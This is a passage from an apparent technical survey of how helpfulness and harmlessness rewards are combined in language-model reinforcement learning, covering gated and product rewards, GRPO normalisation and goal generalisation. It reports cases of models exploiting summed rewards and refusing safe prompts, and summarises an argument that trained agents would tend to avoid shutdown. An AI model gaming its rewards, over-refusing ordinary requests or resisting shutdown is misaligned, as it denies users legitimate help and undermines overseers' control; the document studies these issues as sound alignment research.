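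Developers still divide prompts in this way. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward only safety on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, they reward the smaller of the safety score and the average of safety, utility and honesty. When they replaced this reward design in their method, Beacon, the rate at which Qwen3-8B refused safe prompts rose from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Because they tested the prompt split and the minimum together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

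Beacon's minimum doesn't necessarily favour compromise, either. If honesty were left out, the filing-cabinet rewards would be 0, 0.4 and 0.5, and the policy would refuse 73 per cent of the time. The minimum does favour helping with an ordinary benign question, because a good answer scores well on everything.

A gate can reverse the sign of a reward. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the model writes a plan that identifies the threat in a request, then answers. A safe answer earns 2 points with a correct plan and loses half a point with a wrong one. The penalty is meant to stop the model from earning reward through blanket refusal when it hasn't recognised the danger. But an unsafe answer with a wrong plan gets 0, which is more than a safe answer gets with the same plan, so a separate safety term has to make up the difference.

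### The Inada Reward Transformation

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrowed a concave rule from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person whose satisfaction rises with each extra unit of a good, but by less each time. The value of an extra unit is infinite when the person has none and approaches zero as the supply grows.

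Their Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) sets a threshold for a score, flattens gains above it and multiplies shortfalls below it by a penalty factor. A search on validation data led them to transform harmlessness as follows:

- ln(1 + s) if s is above 0,
- 2s if s is 0 or below.

They then added the unchanged helpfulness score. A point of harmlessness is worth 2 points of helpfulness below the threshold, 1 point just above it and 0.2 points at s = 4. Where harm is worst, the rule departs from the Inada conditions because the slope below the threshold is steep but finite. Enough extra helpfulness can still offset any amount of harm.

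Transforming only one score may not produce a compromise. In the filing-cabinet example with a threshold of 0.4, transforming only the harmlessness score gives the refusal 64 per cent and the partial answer 32 per cent, while transforming both scores gives the partial answer 93 per cent.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger Gemma model compared the IRT model's responses with those of a baseline trained on a plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, it rated the IRT model's response more harmless 75 per cent of the time and more helpful 52 per cent of the time. On harmlessness, 55 per cent of all comparisons were ties.

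Two further runs each removed one half of the transformation:

| Transformation of harmlessness | More harmless than baseline | More helpful than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled penalty and flattened gains | 75% | 52% |
| Doubled penalty only | 65% | 60% |
| Flattened gains only | 88% | 7% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the theory. Flattening the gains never makes a lead in harmlessness worth more than under the sum, and often makes it worth less. The best policy for the new reward should therefore shift towards responses with lower harmlessness scores on every prompt. Instead, the model became so evasive that it rarely won on helpfulness, and the judge rated its responses as more harmless. Either at least one of the two runs ended far from its optimum, or the judge and the reward model measured harmlessness differently. The first possibility would count against the premise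 that training reaches the optimum.

Some of the gain also had little to do with trade-offs. When asked about hot dog toppings, the baseline named none and added that it was not a doctor. It had learned to append disclaimers and smiley faces that raised its scores. A rule that only reduced the reward for this trick would have won many comparisons. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the helpfulness data, so few of them probably put the objectives in conflict. The plain sum also had no comparable search over weights.

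### Safe-completions

The most prominent use of a product of rewards is in the safety training for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier models such as o3 learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. For example, o3 gave a full answer when a user asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge, but refused when the same request sounded more suspicious.

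Safe-completion training scores the response instead, with a reward of

r = h × s,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score covers direct help with the task and also indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal with useful alternatives.

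Indirect help is important because a product alone doesn't distinguish a dangerous response from a useless one. In the filing-cabinet example, full instructions and a bare refusal both earn 0, so they are equally probable. If the refusal included good advice on finding a locksmith and scored 0.5 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.5 and its probability would be 96 per cent. An equal-weight sum with the same scores would give it 90 per cent. So most of that change comes from how the developer scores refusals, not from multiplying.

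Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The models in the other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe responses on dual-use prompts was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. The controlled model was also safer than its refusal-trained counterpart on dual-use prompts, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, the controlled model's were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, as the refusal-trained model often refused without offering any other help.

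Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. Its failures were milder, and its share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower.

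This is good evidence that the whole training package works, but much weaker evidence about the effect of multiplying the scores, because Yuan and colleagues changed other things at the same time. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the new model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. The old method trained models either to comply or to refuse. They did no run that used the new examples and scores but added the scores instead of multiplying them.

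### A sum that paid for each part separately

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a summed reward that went wrong in practice. A 4-billion-parameter model answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia text. Its reward added five parts: the correctness of the answer, a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. Correctness was an F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

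The agent received each part of the reward independently, so a wrong answer could still get the bonus and avoid the penalties. At step 500, about 26.8 per cent of its answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The agent made about one search per question and seemed to base its answers on what it found. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with very long outputs. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

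Verma replaced the sum with

r = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor in front of the bracket is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose one answer has an F1 of 0.4 and a bracket of 0, and another has an F1 of 0.3 and a bracket of 0.3. The sum prefers the second, by 0.6 to 0.4. The gated rule prefers the first, by 0.40 to 0.35.

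According to Verma, the exploitation stopped. The size of the improvement is unclear, because two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. That version also used a new method for keeping its outputs varied. A separate run without the gate did not collapse but did worse. As a side effect, the formula removes the penalty for wasteful searching when an answer is completely wrong. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the policy learns nothing from the extra signals.

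Verma treats the sum's failure as a structural flaw that no change of weights would fix, which is plausible but untested. The failure mildly supports carry-over. The agent gave up correctness for behaviour that was easier to produce because the sum allowed that trade-off, even though the developer did not want it.

Other direct comparisons also tend to favour products, though none concerns harm. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplied rewards for deciding whether to reason, for the reasoning and for the answer, which beat averaging them by 2.3 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains an agent for smart homes, replacing a product with a sum lowered accuracy by 4.62 per cent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found the product better on one benchmark and about equal on two others. All three measured performance, which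 can improve for many reasons, rather than how the model trades one objective against another.

### Whether the policy learned the rule

For any one prompt, a combination rule just assigns a number to each response. A product that gives the partial answer 0.16 produces the same updates as a single scorer that rewards partial answers directly by the same amount. A policy that starts giving safe, general answers may therefore be weighing helpfulness against harm, or only matching a style of answer to a topic. The second explanation is quite likely in safe-completion training, because the model was trained on examples of such answers before any product scored them.

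*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, gives some reason to doubt that policies estimate helpfulness and harm. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Rewording a request barely changes the harm an answer could do, so a policy that estimated helpfulness and harm should respond to all five dual-use prompts in much the same way. Averaged over 20 models, 25 per cent of the dual-use sets produced both safe and unsafe responses. Random sampling may have caused some of these differences, because most of the models didn't always give their most probable response.

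GPT-5.4, which Uppaal and colleagues describe as trained for safe completion, had the highest average helpfulness when unsafe responses counted as zero. But when it gave an unsafe answer to a dual-use prompt, it could often state in a separate test that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal. Recognising a limit is evidently a different skill from keeping to it while writing. Across all the models, 58 per cent of high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, compared with 19 per cent of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. A policy that had learned to "stay general" instead of estimating harm would give unsafe high-level answers. However, the grader was another language model, and its harm ratings on dual-use prompts differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

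A sharper test would check whether harmlessness has more effect on a policy's choices when the responses are more helpful. If two responses are both very helpful (h = 0.9), but one scores 0.2 on harmlessness and the other 0.8, a policy that follows the product with β = 0.1 should favour the safer one by a factor of about 220, relative to the reference model. For two nearly useless responses (h = 0.1), the same difference in harmlessness should produce a factor of only 1.8. Under an equal-weight sum, the factor should be 20 in both cases. Researchers could train one policy on the sum and another on the product, with the same examples, prompts and scorers, then test both on kinds of harm left out of training.

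## Why the written weights differ from the weights that act in training

Even if a developer gives helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of 0.5 each, one signal can easily have several times the other's influence on the policy, because the training algorithm processes the scores before it updates the network. This is a problem for the second premise of the carry-over argument, that the written weights are the weights that act. The problem is easiest to see in GRPO, the training method used in several of the experiments already described.

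### How GRPO turns scores into updates

PPO trains an extra network to predict the policy's reward and compares each response with that prediction. GRPO instead compares responses with each other. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Sample a group of responses, often 4 to 16.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the group's average score and divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the response's *advantage*.
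4. Make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so scores ten times as large would give the same advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size, because it magnifies small differences in reward and shrinks large ones.

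With several rewards, the developer can either add them up before the third step or normalise each one separately and then add the results.

### The effective weight in a sum

Suppose the developer adds first, so the combined reward is r = a × h + b × s. Let σ_h, σ_s and σ_r be the standard deviations of helpfulness, harmlessness and the combined reward within a group. Let Z_h and Z_s be the two scores after subtracting their group averages and dividing by their own standard deviations. Then

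advantage = (a σ_h / σ_r) × Z_h + (b σ_s / σ_r) × Z_s.

The terms in brackets are the effective weights. Each is the written weight times the signal's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for any number of signals.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a written weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. If the scores are uncorrelated, the combined reward has a standard deviation, σ_r, of 0.255, and the effective weights are 0.20 and 0.98, a ratio of 1 to 5. A correlation of −0.8 would raise the effective weights to 0.24 and 1.18, but the ratio would stay the same because both are divided by σ_r. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also finds that dividing by σ_r changes the size of a group's update but not the relative weights.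 In one example with three rewards, a single large-scale reward accounts for 91 per cent of the combined variance and so largely determines σ_r.

If the developer normalises each signal first, the advantage is a × Z_h + b × Z_s, and the ratio is 1 to 1.

### Which order preserves the exchange rate

If the developer meant equal weights to make a point of harmlessness worth a point of helpfulness, adding the rewards before normalizing them preserves that intention. The divisor is the same for every response in the group, so two responses with the same weighted total get the same advantage. A fixed exchange rate requires this, though *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, treats it as a defect because it discards information about how each total came about. Harmlessness has five times the influence in the example only because the responses differ five times as much in harmlessness.

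Normalising the rewards before combining them changes how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. It becomes (b/σ_s) ÷ (a/σ_h) points, which is 0.2 in the example. This rate differs between prompts and shifts during training as the spreads σ_s and σ_h change.

When every reply in a group is one of two kinds, one more helpful and the other more harmless, the size of the harm doesn't affect the advantage. Normalisation makes the harmlessness score Z_s exactly the negative of the helpfulness score Z_h, however large or small the original gaps were. With weights a on helpfulness and b on harmlessness, the advantage is (a − b) × Z_h, so training always favours the kind of reply that scores higher on the objective with the larger weight.

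In the earlier example of a request for a US senator's home address, giving an address scored about 10 points higher than declining on helpfulness but 45 points lower on harmlessness. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, the weighted sum favours declining by about 12 points. In a group containing only these two replies, normalising each score before weighting would favour giving the address. Real groups are more varied, which weakens the effect, but a reply's harm still counts only relative to that of the other replies in its group.

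If equal weights are meant to give each scorer equal influence on training, it is better to normalise the scores before combining them. This aim is reasonable when the scorers' units have no agreed meaning, as with reward models trained separately on comparisons.

A third option is to rescale each reward by a fixed amount. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from a reference set and keeps them constant throughout training. This only changes the units, so the exchange rate between rewards stays constant and the developer can calculate it in advance. But the method also clips extreme values, so beyond a certain point further harm doesn't lower the reward.

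The second premise, taken literally, is false for most runs that add the rewards first, since each reward's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. But the carry-over argument requires only that the exchange rate between rewards stay the same, and within each prompt it does. The balance between prompts is less likely to be preserved. Dividing by σ_r has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by σ_r, so the policy learns stronger preferences on prompts where rewards barely differ. Because all prompts update the same network, what it learns from one can affect its behaviour on another.

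### A lava weight of 0.01

Girgis and colleagues studied the problem for constrained training, where the weights are multipliers that change as training proceeds. Their main theorem describes the effect of changing one multiplier while the sampled group stays the same. If the algorithm adds the main reward and the costs before dividing, raising the multiplier on one cost also changes the shared divisor, which alters the strength of the main reward and every other cost. The change in the divisor depends on how that cost varies with the combined reward.

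When one objective's multiplier is raised, the other objectives keep the same proportions to each other within a group, because the divisor rescales them all equally. Those proportions can shift when the algorithm adds up many groups with different divisors.

To test this, the team built a 10 × 10 gridworld in which an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent received a penalty for stepping on them. The agent's battery lost 5 per cent of its charge at each step, and the agent received a penalty whenever the charge fell below 10 per cent. It could stay in place to recharge.

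One experiment fixed the battery weight at 0 or 0.1 and varied the lava weight from 0 to 1. When the rewards were added before being normalised, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits. When each reward was normalised before being added, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

The formula for effective weights suggests why the two differ. If all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, or all eight fail, and there is no battery cost, only the lava cost varies between attempts. The divisor is then 0.01 times the standard deviation of the lava cost. This 0.01 cancels lava's written weight of 0.01, so lava has the same effect as it would with a weight of 1. Likewise, if a language model's sampled replies to a prompt are all equally helpful, any positive weight on harmlessness has the same effect.

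With adjustable multipliers and a limit of 1 per cent on each cost, adding before normalising again drove both costs close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier. Normalising before adding let the agent incur the cost it was allowed.

### Driving and school mathematics

Girgis and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. The benchmark scores each drive from 0 to 1, and a serious fault such as a collision or leaving the drivable area reduces the score to zero. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning. These are the scores afterwards:

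| Weights | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, tuned to the model's weaknesses | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Adjusted by multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Normalising the rewards before adding them did better in every row than adding them first, but all four policies with fixed weights were worse than the starting model. On a harder set of artificial scenes, the constrained version scored 0.516, compared with 0.436 for adding first, but constrained PPO did slightly better, at 0.536.

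When the team added the rewards first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 during training, yet the policy never reached the target of 99 per cent. It kept improving its progress along the route instead, even though progress by then had a weight near zero. The explanation may be the same as in the lava example. If all the sampled routes stay on the drivable area, or all leave it, progress determines the advantages however small its weight.

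On grade-school maths problems, the main reward was for short reasoning, and correct answers were one of the constraints. Normalising first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1 to 88.7 per cent and lengthened its average response from 120 to 257 tokens. Constrained PPO reached 89.1 per cent with 328 tokens. Accuracy also rose in the two smaller models, from 64.0 to 71.2 per cent in one and from 75.1 to 80.2 per cent in the other.

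These results show that the order of operations can strongly affect a policy. But Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not exactly preserve the original objective. A multiplier that reliably strengthens its constraint is useful even if it no longer sets a fixed penalty per point of cost.

### Translations that stopped being translations

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO could pursue one reward at the expense of the others, so their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward before combining them. In one simulation, two independent rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 5, so ordinary GRPO advantages have correlations with them of about 0.20 and 0.98 respectively. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

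The team then trained models to translate from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, partly because the model replied in English, which scored highly on the readability measure. MO-GRPO scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the starting model's 68.8 per cent of the time, and preferred GRPO's to the starting model's 35.6 per cent of the time.

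When the target language was Chinese, 68.7 per cent of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent for the starting model and 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, 70.7 per cent of outputs were in the wrong language, so the larger scale of one reward was evidently enough to cause the problem.

Ichihara and colleagues call this reward hacking, but GRPO did best by the sum that the developers had written. Its Japanese scores add up to 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO and 1.32 for the starting model. The problem was that this sum poorly described what the developers wanted. When the team added a large penalty for outputs that weren't in Chinese, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2 per cent, and its translations were almost as good as MO-GRPO's.

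Fixed rescaling also avoided the problem. As the team says, this suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, the right values differed between datasets, and the wrong ones could make training unstable.

Normalisation can also make rewards cancel out. On general instructions, the team paired a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. After MO-GRPO training, Llama scored 5.28 and 0.42 on the two rewards, almost unchanged from 5.26 and 0.42. The team considers this the right outcome when two equally important goals conflict. They also warn that equal weights can be unsuitable for goals with different priorities, such as safety and style, and leave the choice of weights to future work.

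### GDPO and rewards with a precondition

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward first in *GDPO*, then normalise the weighted total across the whole batch of prompts. They argue that GRPO loses information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose two responses to a prompt are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, before normalising across the batch.

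In tool-calling tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The model never learned the format when trained using GRPO without the division.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights changes the policy's priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

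They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, because the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness temporarily fell. But moderate changes in weight can leave the policy unchanged even if training works perfectly. If an answer can be both correct and short on most problems, the same policy is optimal for many different weights.

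Changing the reward itself had a larger effect. With equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one had both earned 1 point. Liu and colleagues made the length reward conditional, so that only correct answers could earn it. This is a gate like those discussed earlier. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
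| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The written length weight became a usable control only after the developers stopped rewarding short wrong answers. Lowering it then steadily increased the number of long answers.

### ORPG and the size of the gradients

Normalised signals with equal spreads may still have unequal influence, because each changes the network through its own gradient, and one gradient can be much longer than the other. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a separate gradient for each reward. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each, or only of the less important one if the developer has set a priority. If they agree, it reduces the difference in their influence. For gradients with lengths of 9 and 1, it moves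 the ratio part of the way from 9:1 towards 3:1.

The team trained Qwen3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness, with equal written weights. The scores are averages over three datasets:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

GDPO was barely better than GRPO here, so its gains on other tasks may not extend to helpfulness and harmlessness. ORPG's gains were much larger than the variation between its three training runs. These gains are weak evidence about trade-offs, though, because training used ordinary instructions, on which the gradients were mostly aligned. Training also had no KL penalty, so the gains may simply come from ORPG moving the policy further from its starting point.

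ORPG also does not restore the written weights. It first puts the two signals on a common scale, which preserves the rate at which one trades off against the other. It then adjusts their influence according to gradient lengths, which depend on the current network. The final balance therefore depends partly on training, as it does under the min-norm rule.

In maths, ORPG reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.7 for GRPO and 59.3 for GDPO. Simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.0 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from another change, comparing lengths only among correct answers.

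### Rewards that stop varying

A reward that is the same for every response in a group has no effect on their advantages, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for separately normalised rewards. The same is true when the developer adds the rewards before normalising, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant. The toxicity score in an earlier example, which began at 0.999 out of 1, is close to being constant in this way.

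The harmlessness score can lose influence as the policy becomes safer. Suppose the score is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. Its standard deviation is 0.5 when half the replies are safe, but about 0.1 when 99 per cent are. If the standard deviation of the helpfulness score stays the same, the effective weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness falls to about a fifth of what it was, although the written weights haven't changed.

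At that point, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no unsafe reply, so they provide no information about harm. In a group with exactly one unsafe reply, normalising first gives that reply a harmlessness advantage of −3.9. If half the group were unsafe, each unsafe reply would get only −1. An unsafe reply therefore has a larger effect when unsafe replies are rare in its group.

A reward loses influence on training as it becomes constant across responses, but this doesn't necessarily change the rate at which the policy trades one reward for another. Even the exact gradient would give a constant reward no influence, and the closed-form optimum already accounts for this. The practical danger is that training may never sample a rare but severe harm. The written weight on harmlessness then has no direct effect on that behaviour, and the policy's response depends on its starting model and on what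 it learned from other prompts.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies the written weights by factors that reflect how saturated each reward is. This directs training towards objectives with more room to improve, but the resulting weights no longer express a fixed judgement of value. The paper also shows that batch normalisation can amplify the remaining signal. When there is a single reward and it varies in only a quarter of the groups, batch normalisation doubles the advantages in those groups.

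### Data proportions as unstated weights

Some developers never write separate weights. As Girgis and colleagues note, Constitutional AI in practice reduces helpfulness and harmlessness to a single reward. Bai and colleagues' 2022 assistants likewise learned from one reward model trained on both kinds of comparison. In such cases, the proportion of each kind of data partly determines the trade-off, as weights would.

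Suppose that people judging helpfulness prefer a full answer to the filing-cabinet request over a refusal 90 per cent of the time, and people judging harmlessness prefer it 10 per cent of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the combined preference for the full answer is 50 per cent, and a Bradley–Terry reward model should score the two responses equally. If 70 per cent of the labels concern helpfulness, the combined preference rises to 66 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 0.66 points for the full answer. Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, would give it a lead of 0.88 points.

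The weights differ because mixing data averages the probabilities of a preference, whereas a weighted sum averages the scores. This matters most when the harm is severe. Suppose a request is so dangerous that everyone judging harmlessness prefers the refusal. With equal amounts of data, the combined preference for the full answer is still 45 per cent, so the refusal leads by only 0.2 points, and a more dangerous request could not increase that lead. In a weighted sum of separate scores, a large enough harm could outweigh any given gain in helpfulness.

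This calculation assumes that both groups judge the same pair of responses. In the 2022 data, the helpfulness comparisons came mostly from ordinary requests and the harmlessness comparisons from attempts to provoke harmful responses. A reward model that can distinguish these prompts can learn a separate standard for each, and the proportions of the two kinds of data then matter mainly for ambiguous requests. This may be why a heavier weight on the harmlessness loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness much less in the largest model than in the smallest. Interference between the two kinds of data inside the reward model could also contribute to this difference.

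The mix of prompts used for reinforcement learning can act as another unstated weight because networks share parameters across prompts. If a policy could behave independently on every prompt, adding more helpfulness prompts would not change its best response to a dangerous one. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their over-cautious policies by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts, without adding a new weight to the reward.

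## Whether training behaviour fixes the trade-off in new conflicts

Even if a developer knows the effective weights exactly and the policy follows them on every training prompt, users will still ask it things that training did not cover. The same training behaviour can fit several trade-offs, and these can call for different responses to a new prompt. This counts against the third premise of the carry-over argument, which is that the policy's behaviour in training settles how it responds to new prompts.

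### Two rules that agree in training

Suppose training contains two kinds of prompt, each with two possible responses scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness). For a harmful prompt, a full answer scores (1, 0) and a refusal scores (0, 1). For a benign prompt, a full answer scores (1, 1) and a refusal scores (0, 1).

One policy, the sum policy, gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and harmlessness a weight of 0.6, then picks the response with the highest total. Another, the threshold policy, discards any response with harmlessness below 0.4, then picks the most helpful one left.

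| Prompt | Options | Weighted totals | Sum policy | Threshold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in training | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.40, 0.60 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Benign, in training | (1, 1) or (0, 1) | 1.00, 0.60 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| New | (1, 0.3) or (0.2, 0.5) | 0.58, 0.38 | (1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.5) |

The policies agree throughout training and disagree on the new prompt. More training on the same two kinds of prompt would never separate them.

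Training behaviour doesn't even determine the weights in the sum. The harmful and benign prompts show only that a point of harmlessness is worth more than a point of helpfulness, and that helpfulness is worth something. Any weight on helpfulness between 0 and 0.5 fits both. On the new prompt, the more helpful response scores 0.8 points higher on helpfulness and 0.2 points lower on harmlessness. A sum would favour the safer response only if a point of harmlessness were worth more than 4 points of helpfulness, which means a weight on helpfulness below 0.2.

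Adding the new prompt to training would rule out some combining rules but still leave more than one. If the reward favours (1, 0.3), the threshold can't be 0.4, but a threshold of 0.2 would agree with the sum on all three prompts. Separating those two would take another prompt, such as a choice between (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.9), where the threshold policy would pick the slightly more helpful response and the sum policy would pick the much safer one.

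A policy trained with a KL penalty gives probabilities, which carry more information than a single choice but still may not determine the trade-off on a new prompt. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the sum policy refuses the harmful prompt 88 per cent of the time and answers the benign one 98 per cent of the time. A policy trained on a different reward, 0.4 times helpfulness plus a bonus of 0.6 whenever harmlessness is at least 0.4, has exactly the same percentages. On the new prompt, the sum policy gives the more helpful response 88 per cent of the time, and the bonus policy gives it 6 per cent. So the third premise can fail even if training reaches the exact optimum and the written weights are the ones that take effect.

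### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define this ambiguity in general terms. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in each state it visited during training. Both rules in the example belong to such a set.

They assume that the agent learns one of the goals compatible with its training, and that each is equally likely. Every state has its own reward in their setting, so a goal stays compatible if the rewards of states the agent never visited are swapped. From this they prove that most compatible goals would lead the agent to avoid being shut down in a new situation. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can repeatedly receive the reward for a state it can return to. If it can reach n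 such states, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. The proof requires that the agent values future rewards highly and that the new situation is cut off from every state seen in training.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. In the example above, if every helpfulness weight between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely, 60 per cent of the weighted sums favour the more helpful response to the new prompt. If the policy has instead learned a threshold, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, 30 per cent of the thresholds favour the more helpful response, 20 per cent favour the safer one, and the other 50 per cent reject both. The forecast therefore depends on which family of rules a network tends to learn, and the training prompts provide no evidence about that.

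The goals a model learns in real training are not random. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tried first. A model that refuses certain topics before reinforcement learning may therefore get better at recognising those topics instead of learning to estimate harm.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to think the outcome is predictable. Its researchers trained agents in over 100 different ways, tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and built a method that predicts an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. The predictions fitted the results well. If a similar method worked for language models, developers could forecast a trade-off that the training prompts leave open, but they would need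 to know much more about the training than the rule for combining rewards.

### Agents that kept collecting shields

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training may produce such an agent whenever the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals. The result does not establish how often this happens.

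*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows this happening in a simple grid world. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time a monster hits it. Shields earn nothing, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, the hit destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone.

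Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a world without them. In the test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen the monsters disappear, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

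This resembles the question about helpfulness and harm, because a shield's value depends on the danger it protects against. The short-episode agent learned a balance between apples and shields that suited dangerous conditions, and it kept much of that balance in safe ones. Its reward was correct, and its training contained the relevant information, since it earned points for apples and never for shields, but too few training situations made that difference matter.

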